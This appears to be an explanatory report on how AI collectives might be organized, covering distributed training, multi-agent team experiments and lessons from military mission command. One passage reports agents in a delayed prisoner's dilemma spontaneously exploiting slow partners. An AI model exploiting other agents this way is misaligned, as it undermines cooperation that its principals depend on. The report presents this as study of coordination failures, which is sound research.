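The company's next model, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters. According to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, the company trained it with reinforcement learning on 512 NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI notes that this run was centralized, so it does not show that reinforcement learning across scattered sites works for larger models.

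### How far can it scale?

Volunteers and small companies are still far behind the largest AI developers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest models overall. The computing used for internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and at those rates internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

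Epoch AI did not expect the projects to catch up this decade. It thought better methods could overcome the limits on bandwidth, but doubted that the projects could gather enough chips. It estimated that they could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, based on the volunteer computing project Folding@home and the network that runs Bitcoin.

Newer runs have not clearly changed this picture. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of decentralized training, describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on independently owned computers earlier in the year. In June, the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips, some of them in gaming computers. The article calls such models "frontier-scale", but even the larger one has about a ninth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.

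A large AI company could link its own data centres instead, which is closer to what a hybrid collective would need. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites and to spread training across several mainly when a run needs more than about 10 gigawatts. A single site is simpler to run and can use any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. The main reason to spread out is that it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in many places than 10 gigawatts in one. Epoch AI considers the distributed design less reliable because every link between sites can fail. That objection is strongest for training that synchronizes at every step, and Decoupled DiLoCo partly addresses it.

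Distributed training also complicates rules that count computing site by site. Suppose a rule covers any data centre that performs more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run. Ten sites could each perform 3 × 10²⁵ and together train a model at three times the threshold without any of them being covered. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that single large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organizations control them. Counting all the computing in a run across sites would work for a company with several large sites, which are still easy to find. It would be harder to enforce against thousands of volunteers whose computers have no single owner, though this is less urgent for now because the models they train are well behind the frontier.

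### Does success in training carry over to decisions?

Training suits loose synchronization unusually well because the sites can average their results. If one site moves a parameter to 0.90 and another moves it to 0.80, 0.85 is a sensible compromise. But if one cluster plans a factory in Spain and another plans one in Poland, the two plans have no useful average.

A missing learner also does less harm than a missing decision-maker. The synchronizer can continue with only some of the learners because their data are largely interchangeable. But a cluster that is out of contact may be the only one with the news that a supplier has gone bankrupt. A quorum for decisions therefore has to include the clusters with the relevant information, however many others are present. Weighting the clusters' opinions would also be hard, since a cluster that has processed more tokens does not necessarily make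 better decisions.

Later training steps can also usually repair a merger that makes the model slightly worse, but a cluster can't take back money it has already spent. The INTELLECT-2 results on staleness are also for mathematics and coding problems, whose correct answers stay the same while the parameters are being sent, whereas a competitor's prices may change in that time.

The results apply best to shared learning. Bostrom imagined copies of a program that regularly merge what they know, and DiLoCo is a practical way for distant copies to do something similar with their parameters. Douillard and colleagues found that it works well even when the sites train on different kinds of data. That is encouraging for a collective whose clusters do different jobs, although merging what sites learn from text is easier than merging months of experience in fields such as negotiation and chip design.

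The same approach works for some judgments that are similar enough to training. Clusters that forecast demand for a product can average their estimates, leave out a cluster that does not reply, and correct the result the next week. But when they use the forecast to decide where to build a factory, they have to agree on one location.

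## Do teams of AI agents gain from a hierarchy?

When clusters have to agree on one factory site, someone has to compare the proposals and choose. In a team of AI agents, this is often the job of an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. An orchestrator uses extra time and tokens, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the benefits justify it.

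### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them, sometimes over several rounds.
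- In a decentralized team, all the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- In a "hybrid" team, an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

Unlike the hierarchical hybrid, this "hybrid" has only a few agents, no separate clusters and no slow links, so its results provide little evidence about groups at distant sites. "Mixed team" is a less confusing name for it.

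Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and a matched budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table compares success rates for single agents and centralized teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
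| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The simple average of the six is 45.5% for single agents and 44.0% for centralized teams, so an orchestrator made little difference overall, but the effect depended on the task. In financial analysis, all four kinds of team did much better than a single agent. One agent could read the news about a merger while a second studied the companies' official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and searched less widely.

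All four did worse in *Minecraft*, where the agents had to craft objects in a fixed series of steps. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to craft the wall, although only the crafting job was necessary. Success fell by 39% in mixed teams and by 70% in independent ones.

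Teams also gained less on tasks that one agent could already do fairly well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%, above which the overhead of coordination tends to outweigh the remaining room for improvement. This finding held up best in their statistical checks. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones will pass the threshold on more tasks, so a collective might then give teams only its hardest problems.

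They also fitted a formula to predict success from the model, the task and several measures of coordination. Its R² was 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in cases kept out of the fit. A simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was more useful for ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

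The samples were small. The software and command-line benchmarks used 20 tasks for each combination, which typically leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. The other four benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks. Small differences, such as the one for software repair, may be due to chance, but the results for financial analysis and *Minecraft* are too large to dismiss as chance.

### What coordination costs

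Kim and colleagues measured overhead by counting turns, each one an exchange of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns per attempt, a centralized team 27.7 and a mixed team 44.3. The mixed team took more than six times as many turns as the single agent, an overhead of 515%. If 4,800 tokens have to cover 44.3 turns, each turn gets about 108 tokens, compared with 667 for a single agent.

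The extra conversation did not help. In the paper, mixed teams succeeded 45.2% of the time on average and centralized teams 46.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mixed teams also had more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

The number of turns rises faster than the number of agents. For a team of *n* agents, Kim and colleagues estimate that

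turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, nine agents in one team need about 132 turns. They could instead form three groups of three, with one representative from each joining a fourth group to combine the results. Each of the four groups needs about 23.6 turns, for a total of about 94. For 27 agents, one large team needs about 824 turns, while three levels of such groups need about 307.

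This calculation supports the hybrid even when all the agents are in one building, because the hybrid reduces turns of conversation rather than network delay. Adding a 100 ms round trip across an ocean to each of a centralized team's 27.7 turns would lengthen the whole attempt by less than 3 seconds. But the formula comes from average results for very small teams, and the hybrid saves turns only if each group can work with summaries from the others. Groups that keep needing details from each other would soon use up the turns they had saved.

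An orchestrator can also catch mistakes before they spread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, mixed teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents. Error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success once the researchers allowed for other measures of coordination.

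Checking does seem to help with some mistakes. Agents working alone forgot or ignored earlier information at a rate of 16–25%, depending on the task, and in centralized teams the rate fell to 8.3%. The orchestrator may not need to be the strongest model. In a separate test on web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. If this holds for other tasks, a collective could keep several weaker models as spare hubs.

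### Assigning work in advance

The budgets in that study were for tokens, but a collective may care more about finishing quickly. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured how long teams of up to five agents took to complete programming projects. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each project had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many had to wait for others.

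In the first experiment, the researchers assigned every subtask in advance. Speedup, the time one agent takes divided by the time the team takes, followed the pattern of Amdahl's law. Teams gained most when 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent and almost nothing when 16 depended on each other. In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks as they worked.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
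|---|---|---|
| Median speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-organizing team took 14% longer than one agent. Agents in these teams sometimes edited the same file at once, and one agent's work silently overwrote another's. They also rewrote files teammates had finished and started on functions before the parts those functions needed were ready. They sent more messages than the preassigned teams and had more rounds in which they talked without completing anything.

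One advantage of choosing tasks freely was that faster agents could take over the remaining work when another agent was slow. A preassigned team had to wait, and it waited longest on projects with many dependencies, where one slow agent could hold up everything that came after it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes the same weakness in teams that compare answers only after every member has finished.

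The experiment is a favourable test of planning in advance, because the researchers assigned the subtasks themselves and already knew all the dependencies. An AI orchestrator would have to discover the dependencies and spend time planning, and it would sometimes make mistakes, so its teams would probably do worse than 1.36.

A hybrid could use both methods. The hub would assign whole components to clusters, and the agents in each cluster would divide the smaller jobs among themselves. An agent could then take over from a slow neighbour without asking the hub, and the cluster could lock each file while an agent edits it. This combination would keep the most serious conflicts inside a cluster, where fast links make them easier to prevent, but Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test it.

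### A case against the orchestrator

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from more than 25,000 runs with 4 to 256 agents. The tasks resembled business projects, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and an AI judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1. The study compares four main methods:

- With a coordinator, one agent plans the work and assigns the roles, and the others then do their parts at the same time.
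- In the sequential method, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or decides to contribute nothing.
- In the broadcast method, all the agents first announce what they intend to do, and then make their final choices.
- In the shared method, all the agents choose at once, with only a record of past roles to guide them.

In a pilot with eight agents, the sequential method scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. The sequential method again scored higher with 16 agents on difficult projects, by 0.875 to 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by similar margins with two other models.

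Despite the paper's title, the most autonomous method did worst. The best method has agents work in a fixed order, which is a strong form of structure, but lets them choose their roles. Agents used this freedom to fill gaps in the work of earlier agents.

Dochkina argues that only capable models benefit from choosing their own roles. In a test with eight agents, free choice raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Two models are too few to show how capable a model must be to benefit. A capability threshold also doesn't explain why the sequential method beat the coordinator, because GLM-5 did better with the sequential method too, as did the small GPT-4.1-mini in the pilot.

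Taking turns is slow. If each agent works for one minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes, while a coordinator and its workers need two. With 256 agents, taking turns requires more than four hours. Dochkina suggests letting groups work one after another, with the agents in each group working at the same time. In groups of 16, 256 agents would finish in 16 minutes, but the agents in a group could no longer see each other's finished work and might duplicate it.

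### A case for more layers

In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organized agents like a company. A top layer plans the work and chooses the staff, a middle layer drafts and reviews an answer, and a bottom layer puts it into final form. They compared this with a flat team in which seven agents with the same kinds of jobs discussed the problem as equals. They tested both on reading and reasoning questions, using three models.

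The hierarchy scored higher than the flat team with every model on two of the three benchmarks. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from 28.8 to 63.4. On MuSR, a test with questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models, in one case by 69.0 to 59.5. The hierarchy used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than the flat team in every case.

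Much of this saving comes from the top layer's ability to assign an easy question to one agent, while the flat team uses every agent on every question. The hierarchy still used far more tokens than a single agent. For GPT-5 mini on SQuAD 2.0, it used about 3,200 tokens per question, compared with about 460 for the single agent.

The gains on SQuAD 2.0 may also come partly from how the test is scored. Single agents always tried to answer questions that had no answer, and flat teams almost always did. The hierarchy declined to answer between 19% and 37% of these questions. The test also measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so a long explanation gets a low score even if it is right. One agent had the final say on the form of the answer in the hierarchy, but was one of several equals in the flat team. Wang and colleagues found much smaller gains on multiple-choice tests,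 where the form of the answer matters less.

### Why the experiments disagree

The four studies use similar words for different arrangements and measure different things.

| Study | Form of hierarchy | Alternative | Main measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Orchestrator assigns and checks | Single agent or debate | Success rate | Depends on the task |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | Researchers assign in advance | Agents choose at the same time | Time | Hierarchy |
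| Dochkina | Coordinator assigns once | Agents choose in turn | Judged quality | Agents choosing in turn |
| Wang and colleagues | Layers plan, review and finish | Discussion among equals | Score and tokens | Hierarchy, in most cases |

Dochkina's coordinator plans the work before anyone starts and never sees the results, so it cannot correct a bad assignment. The orchestrators in the other two studies with AI managers check the work. Dochkina's coordinator may have lost because it did not review the drafts.

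The studies' findings on self-organization are also more consistent than they seem. In both Mieczkowski's experiment and Dochkina's, agents that choose their work at the same time do badly because they cannot see what the others are about to do. Agents do well when they choose after reading finished work. An orchestrator that checks results and a queue of agents that read each other's results both provide this information, and both seem to work better than planning without it.

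This is only part of the explanation. Wang's flat teams could also read each other's contributions, and their success on MuSR suggests that the benefits of open discussion sometimes outweigh its drawbacks. A hierarchy that passes on only summaries would be worst at problems like murder mysteries, where a detail that one agent leaves out of a summary may be the vital clue.

The evidence on quality is also weaker than the evidence on time. Dochkina used AI judges and invented tasks, and acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers. Mieczkowski measured times and test failures, which do not depend on a judge's preferences, but did so on small programming projects with known dependencies.

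### Do AI collectives need fewer layers?

Copies of one model communicate faster than people and may also share the same goals. Genewein and colleagues argue that a single centre could therefore gather information from a very large collective and direct it, with less need for a deep hierarchy. On this view, the organization becomes more centralized but also flatter, with fewer managers between the centre and the workers.

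Dochkina's results partly support this. As the number of agents grew from 4 to 64, the longest chain of dependence between them grew from one level to two, which is shallow by human standards for a group that size. The agents also formed slightly deeper hierarchies for harder tasks without being told to.

Other results suggest that bandwidth is not the main limit. In Kim's experiments, success stopped improving at about 0.4 messages per turn. Wang's flat teams used roughly two to five times as many tokens as the hierarchy. In both cases, agents used their budgets to write messages, read them and decide what to do about them, and a faster link would not have reduced that work.

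This limit determines how many layers of managers a collective needs. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a 500-token report, for a total of 5 million tokens. An orchestrator that can use only 50,000 tokens at a time can read 100 reports, so it can supervise 100 agents directly. The collective could then have two layers of managers: 100 local leaders, each with 100 agents, and one hub that reads the leaders' summaries. Three layers would be enough for a million agents. A human organization in which each manager supervises ten people needs four layers for 10,000 workers and six for a million.

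The hub could also run 10,000 copies of itself, so that every agent could talk to one. Each copy would then know about only one agent, so the copies would still need a hierarchy among themselves or some other way to combine what they had learned.

These results do not rule out much flatter organizations in the future. Kim and colleagues note that agents could one day exchange their internal numerical states instead of text, so they would not have to put every thought into words. Better models might also choose more carefully which messages to read. For current agents, the evidence favours a hierarchy with few layers over no hierarchy. That suits the hierarchical hybrid, which needs only a leader in each cluster and a hub connecting the clusters.

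Larger teams do not always do better. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more. Dochkina found no significant change in quality between 64 agents and 256, although the cost rose 4.6-fold and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams chose to do nothing. Dochkina's tasks were easy enough that even the smaller teams scored about 0.96, which left extra agents little to improve, so 256 agents may still be useful on a large project. None of these experiments tested anything close to a collective of 10,000.

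### Paying for speed with tokens

A team that wastes tokens can still be worth using if it saves enough time. Genewein and colleagues cite Ord (2026) among recent studies of this trade-off between speed and total token use. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that, on projects in which most subtasks depended on each other, preassigned teams used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast. If the single agent takes an hour and costs $10, the team takes 53 minutes and costs $58, which is $48 more to save seven minutes.

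Self-organizing teams used more tokens as the number of agents grew, but they did not get faster. Preassigned teams did much better on projects with independent subtasks, where their speed rose roughly as much as their token use.

A collective racing a rival might pay $48 to save seven minutes. But if its supply of chips is fixed, the chips running a wasteful team are unavailable for other work, so finishing one project slightly sooner may delay five others. A collective should therefore use large teams for the few tasks that hold up everything else, and single agents for the rest.

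Figures from deployed systems are scarce. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic that its agents used 15 times more tokens, but they do not give the baseline. That increase would be modest for a research project if the baseline were an ordinary chat, but very high if it were one agent doing the same project. Genewein and colleagues list recent projects, including the port of the 500,000-line program Bun to another language in under two weeks, but they do not say how a single agent would have compared.

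### Long delays and broken links

None of the four main studies put groups of agents at separate sites and then delayed or cut the links between them. There may be no published experiment of this kind. The closest experiments deal with delays between individual agents, faulty messages and the loss of single members.

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had agents play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. As delays grew, the agents began to exploit slow responses without being told to. Very long delays reduced the cycles of exploitation, so cooperation was lowest at moderate delays. A collective that rewards each cluster separately could have the same problem, but the result applies less to copies with fully shared goals.

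Dochkina removed either a random agent or one that served as a hub from teams of 32, and quality recovered within one round of work. But every agent had a direct link to every other, so the remaining agents could all still reach each other. In a team split between two sites, a broken link between the sites could cut off half the agents from the other half.

Research on how networks affect agents has only recently begun to address such problems. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) examines agents that run on phones, nearby servers and distant data centres. A distant server may have more computing power, but its answer is useless if it arrives after the deadline. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) distinguishes between a fault in the network, the faulty message that an agent receives, and the effect on the team's result. This distinction matters for a hybrid because distant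 clusters exchange so few messages that losing one could do more harm than it would within a busy local cluster. For example, a cluster that misses the day's only summary could keep working on an abandoned plan, even though losing one of a thousand chat messages may do no harm.

Mieczkowski's programming projects would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could divide the 20 subtasks between two groups of agents, delay every message between the groups by an hour, and cut the link completely in some runs. They could then compare the time and the number of failed tests with those of a single group of the same size. They could also vary the number of dependencies between the groups to measure how separable a project must be for the hybrid to be worth using.

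## What does military mission command show?

Armies have long had to plan for units to keep fighting when radios fail or messengers get lost. Many Western armies do this through mission command, in which commanders set the purpose of an operation but let subordinates decide how to achieve it.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) is the main American manual on the subject and implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces. Its case for the method starts from the premise that no commander has the knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle, and that a subordinate on the spot often understands the local situation better.

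### What an order contains

Mission command divides decisions between a commander and subordinates in several ways:

- The commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state, by which subordinates can act without further orders if the plan fails. It should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.
- A mission order gives each unit a task and the reason for it, but not the method.
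- Boundaries on a map show where each unit may operate, so that neighbours do not get in each other's way.
- Reserved decisions are those the commander does not delegate.
- Disciplined initiative is the duty to depart from the plan when it no longer fits the situation, but only in ways that serve the intent.

The right amount of freedom depends on the task. The manual recommends tighter control when several units have to act together in a short time, as in a river crossing, and looser control when they do not, as in the pursuit of a retreating enemy. The balance can change within one operation. A helicopter assault needs exact timing until the troops land, but timing matters much less afterwards.

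### An order to a unit that loses contact

In this invented example, a division has to get a supply column across a river by dawn on Friday. On Wednesday, its headquarters orders a battalion to take the north bridge by Thursday night. The stated intent is to open a crossing for the column and to have both banks in friendly hands at the end. The battalion's area stops at a railway line, beyond which a neighbouring battalion is fighting. Only headquarters may decide to blow up a bridge, because the whole division may need it later.

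On Thursday afternoon, the battalion loses radio contact, and its scouts find that the north bridge has collapsed. A smaller bridge 3 km to the south, still inside the battalion's area, is intact. Following the manual, the battalion commander takes four steps:

1. Try to reach headquarters, report the problem and recommend a solution. Nobody answers, and waiting until morning would miss the deadline.
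2. Compare the order with the intent. Capturing a collapsed bridge no longer helps the column, but capturing the southern one may.
3. Weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the wider operation. The neighbouring battalion expects troops near the north bridge to protect its flank, so one company stays there.
4. Act, and report as soon as contact returns. The battalion takes the southern bridge, but does not blow it up even if the enemy threatens to recapture it.

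Knowing the commander's intent keeps the battalion from spending the night on a useless bridge, but the battalion still can't tell whether the smaller bridge can carry the column's trucks, which only headquarters may know. A cluster in a hybrid would have the same problem. Its order could set agreed interfaces as boundaries and reserve irreversible commitments for the hub, and the cluster could still lack a fact that nobody thought to include.

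### Prussian origins

Prussian reformers began to develop these ideas after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who kept intervening would take over other people's work and soon have more than he could do. The German army wrote this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

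American regulations of 1905 advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, since the situation might change on the way. On this view, the longer an order will take to arrive, the more it should focus on purpose and leave out method.

Armies have found mission command harder to practise than to write into doctrine. General Townsend, then head of the army's training command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Some saw a large difference between the official method and what their superiors did.

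### Large headquarters are easy targets

Armies also face a trade-off between clustering and dispersal. A headquarters works best when its staff share a room, but one strike can then kill them all. In *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, Beagle, Slider and Arrol (2023) count 22 Ukrainian attacks over eight months in 2022 on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, an airfield near Kherson. The targets included the headquarters of two armies and a corps. They argue that the loss of coordination eventually forced the Russians out of the area. Ukraine was also attacking the bridges that supplied those troops, so the strikes on headquarters were only part of the reason the Russians left.

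The article, by three US Army officers, describes what a headquarters gives up to become harder to destroy:

| | Works best | Survives best |
|---|---|---|
| People | Many specialists who meet face to face | Few people forward, with help from the rear |
| Information | High bandwidth and full access to data | Selected data and virtual meetings |
| Site | One large, fixed post | Several small, mobile posts that can replace each other |

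American headquarters have stayed large partly because of how the army trains. *The Army Needs to Build Better Command Posts* (Lynch, 2026) reports that training centres judge staffs mainly on the quality of their planning, which is better when everyone is together. Exercises rarely punish a headquarters for being an easy target, because staff who spent the exercise recovering from simulated attacks would learn little about planning. Developers of an AI collective could make the same mistake if they measured its speed every day but never tested the loss of a site.

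A headquarters split between several buildings loses less in a single strike. Lynch reports that splitting it also makes informal cooperation harder, though shared maps and chat programs make up for much of this. AI agents that already communicate in text would be hindered less than human staff.

Dispersed posts also depend more on their communication links. Turner (2026), in *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace*, reports that more than 3,000 radios and 300 Starlink satellite terminals are lost in Ukraine each month. Enemy forces can strike a target as little as three minutes after detecting it. An army that replaces one headquarters with five therefore has to expect some of them to be out of contact at any time. *Targeted and Exposed*, a 2026 article in the army bulletin Protection, accordingly recommends combining dispersal with mission orders and asks commanders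 to let subordinates use their initiative without fear of punishment.

Wavell Room (2023), a British military website, describes an effort by the British army to leave people and equipment in safer places and deploy only those who need to be near the fighting. This protects the staff but makes the forward commander depend on a long communications link. Lynch also doubts that it protects the commander much, since even a single vehicle near the front is now likely to be seen.

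A small command post cannot always take over from a large one. Beagle and colleagues point out that a brigade's headquarters, which normally directs a few thousand soldiers, may have to replace a division's headquarters if that is destroyed, but cannot do so quickly. They want any post to be able to serve any commander, as long as it can reach the data. A collective of copies is closer to this ideal, because a new copy of the hub's orchestrator needs only suitable chips, the model and up-to-date records.

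Even a crude recovery can be valuable. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggests that Russian forces have partly learned to keep functioning when they lose effectiveness. It argues that such a force may be harder to beat than a sophisticated one that collapses when its preferred system breaks, but cautions that Russia has not solved the problem of recovery.

### Hub-and-spoke air bases

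The US Air Force has chosen a layout much like the hierarchical hybrid. Under Agile Combat Employment, aircraft operate from a large base, the hub, and several smaller airfields, the spokes. They move between these bases so that a missile attack cannot destroy all the aircraft at once. The hub keeps the heavy repair equipment and most of the supplies. Commanders can agree in advance that a spoke will take over certain decisions under stated conditions, such as a loss of contact.

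The main drawback of spreading aircraft across several bases is duplication, because every airfield needs fuel, guards and a fire crew, however few aircraft it has. Suppose each base needs 50 people for these services and another 10 for each aircraft. One base with 24 aircraft needs 290 people, while six bases with four aircraft each need 540, or 86% more. In return, the loss of one base means losing four aircraft instead of 24. The air force reduces the extra staff by training people to do several jobs. It also stores supplies at the spokes in advance.

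Each AI cluster, whatever its size, has similar needs, such as spare power, a copy of the model and a local store of data. As with aircraft, many small sites are safer than a few large ones only until duplication leaves too few resources for the work itself. The spoke airbases also depend on the hub for major repairs, so the layout protects the aircraft better than it protects their long-term ability to fly.

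### Do subordinates understand the intent?

Mission command works only if a subordinate who is out of contact does roughly what the commander would want. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested this with four active battalions in the 1990s. Each battalion commander received a realistic order from brigade level and had a week to write his own, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs.

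Shattuck next gave them two surprises. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its task, though the company could still achieve the battalion's wider goal. In the other, the company succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander said what he expected his companies to do. Without hearing his answer, the company commanders said what they would do. This gave 32 decisions to compare.

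The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%, matched their intent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by luck. Another three differed substantially from the expected answer, but the battalion commander accepted them because the reasoning was broadly right. That leaves 11 real matches, or 34%.

Successful company commanders worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred back to the statement of intent, and planned to coordinate with their neighbours. Unsuccessful commanders generally did not refer to the intent. Some refused to act without more information, and some stuck to their original task after events elsewhere had made it pointless. In a few cases, the two officers understood a standard term such as "delay" differently. How long the officers had worked together, from one week to 21 months,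 made no clear difference.

The sample is small, so the true rate of real matches could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The officers also worked on paper, without an enemy or the pressure of combat. The test measured agreement with the commander rather than success, and a company commander who disagreed may sometimes have had the better idea. Even so, the result is a serious warning for any organization that expects a short statement to keep separated groups acting as its leaders intend.

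Disagreement matters more as the number of units grows. If each of four companies independently has a 53% chance of acting as its commander expects, the chance that all four do is only 8%. If each has a 34% chance, the chance that all four do is just over 1%. A plan that needs every unit to guess correctly will usually fail, so it is safer to give units tasks that remain useful when one of them guesses wrong.

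### Hierarchies and networks in the laboratory

Other researchers have used a computer game called ELICIT to compare hierarchies with networks. Seventeen players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, and its target, place and time. Each player receives four of the 68 clues, and none can solve the problem alone.

Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In the hierarchy, one leader supervised four teams, each responsible for one of four questions. Players could send clues directly to anyone, but everyone except the leader could see only their own team's shared page. The "edge" organization (unrelated to edge computing) had no leader, and everyone could see all four pages.

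The networked groups averaged 0.47 for speed and the hierarchies 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the fastest. That is a difference of about nine minutes in sessions of up to 65 minutes. Accuracy was 0.69 for networks and 0.66 for hierarchies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The networks' speed advantage appeared only in sessions where players could also exchange notes on their current theory of the plot. In those sessions, networks scored 0.47 for speed and hierarchies 0.25. Without notes, networks scored 0.45 and hierarchies 0.47. This second comparison is less reliable because the networks were made up of information science students and the hierarchies of students with special operations or intelligence backgrounds. Exchanging theories improved accuracy in both kinds of group.

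Changing from a network to a hierarchy could slow a group down. One group's speed score fell from 0.50 in its second session as a network to 0.15 in its next session as a hierarchy, which took almost 23 minutes longer. A group that changed from a hierarchy to a network became faster immediately. A hybrid that switches between a hub and local control should therefore practise both, and some delay is likely when the hub takes over again.

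The results are weaker evidence about separated clusters than they seem. All the links worked, and the hierarchy limited what players could see as well as setting who was in charge, so a hierarchy with open records might have done better. Leweling and Nissen also treated the 210 answers as separate cases, though many came from the same people or from players who had shared information in the same session. This makes the findings look more certain than they are.

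The task may also have pushed both kinds of group towards the same structure. In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen examined who sent messages to whom in ELICIT data from seven sites. Both the hierarchies and the supposedly leaderless groups came to resemble a star, in which information flows to a central person. A star suits a puzzle whose one fixed answer depends on gathering every clue. Stanton and colleagues suggest testing groups on a problem that keeps changing, which would be a better guide to most military operations and to competition between firms.

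Later researchers replaced the human players with software because, as Manso (2012) explains in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT*, people behaved too unpredictably for researchers to control exactly how each group was organized. Grant and de Waard (2014), in *Reconciling Hierarchical & Edge Organizations*, propose layered networks of agents that combine features of both forms. Their design is close to the hybrid, but they do not establish how well it would perform.

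### The gap at the Marne

Germany's invasion of France in 1914 is a case of local initiative going wrong. Alexander von Kluck commanded the First Army, on the far right of the German line, next to Karl von Bülow's Second Army. Both men reported to Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke. His headquarters in Luxembourg was more than 200 km from Kluck's army, with no telephone line to it, and wireless messages could take most of a day.

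On the night of 2 September, the younger Moltke sent an order whose purpose was to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. It gave Kluck the task of following behind the Second Army and protecting the German flank. But Kluck's army was already ahead of the Second Army, and he thought it was the only one close enough to drive the French south-east. He put the purpose before the task and crossed the Marne.

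On 5 September, a new French army from the direction of Paris met the corps Kluck had left to guard his flank. Over the next few days, Kluck pulled back the rest of his army to fight the French, including two corps that had been protecting Bülow's right. This opened a gap of about 50 km between the two German armies, covered by little more than cavalry. British and French troops advanced into the gap.

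Moltke still had no clear picture of the battle. On 8 September, he sent a staff officer, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies by car with spoken instructions. Historians dispute exactly what those instructions were. The next day, Bülow decided to retreat. Hentsch then told the First Army to retreat too, although its staff believed they were winning.

Each of Kluck's choices is defensible on its own. If he had left the two corps beside Bülow, the French might have defeated his weakened flank and reached the rear of his army. His choices caused trouble because the two armies depended on each other along their shared edge and no nearby commander had authority over both. In Thompson's terms, the armies were reciprocally interdependent, but they coordinated through a distant centre that received outdated reports.

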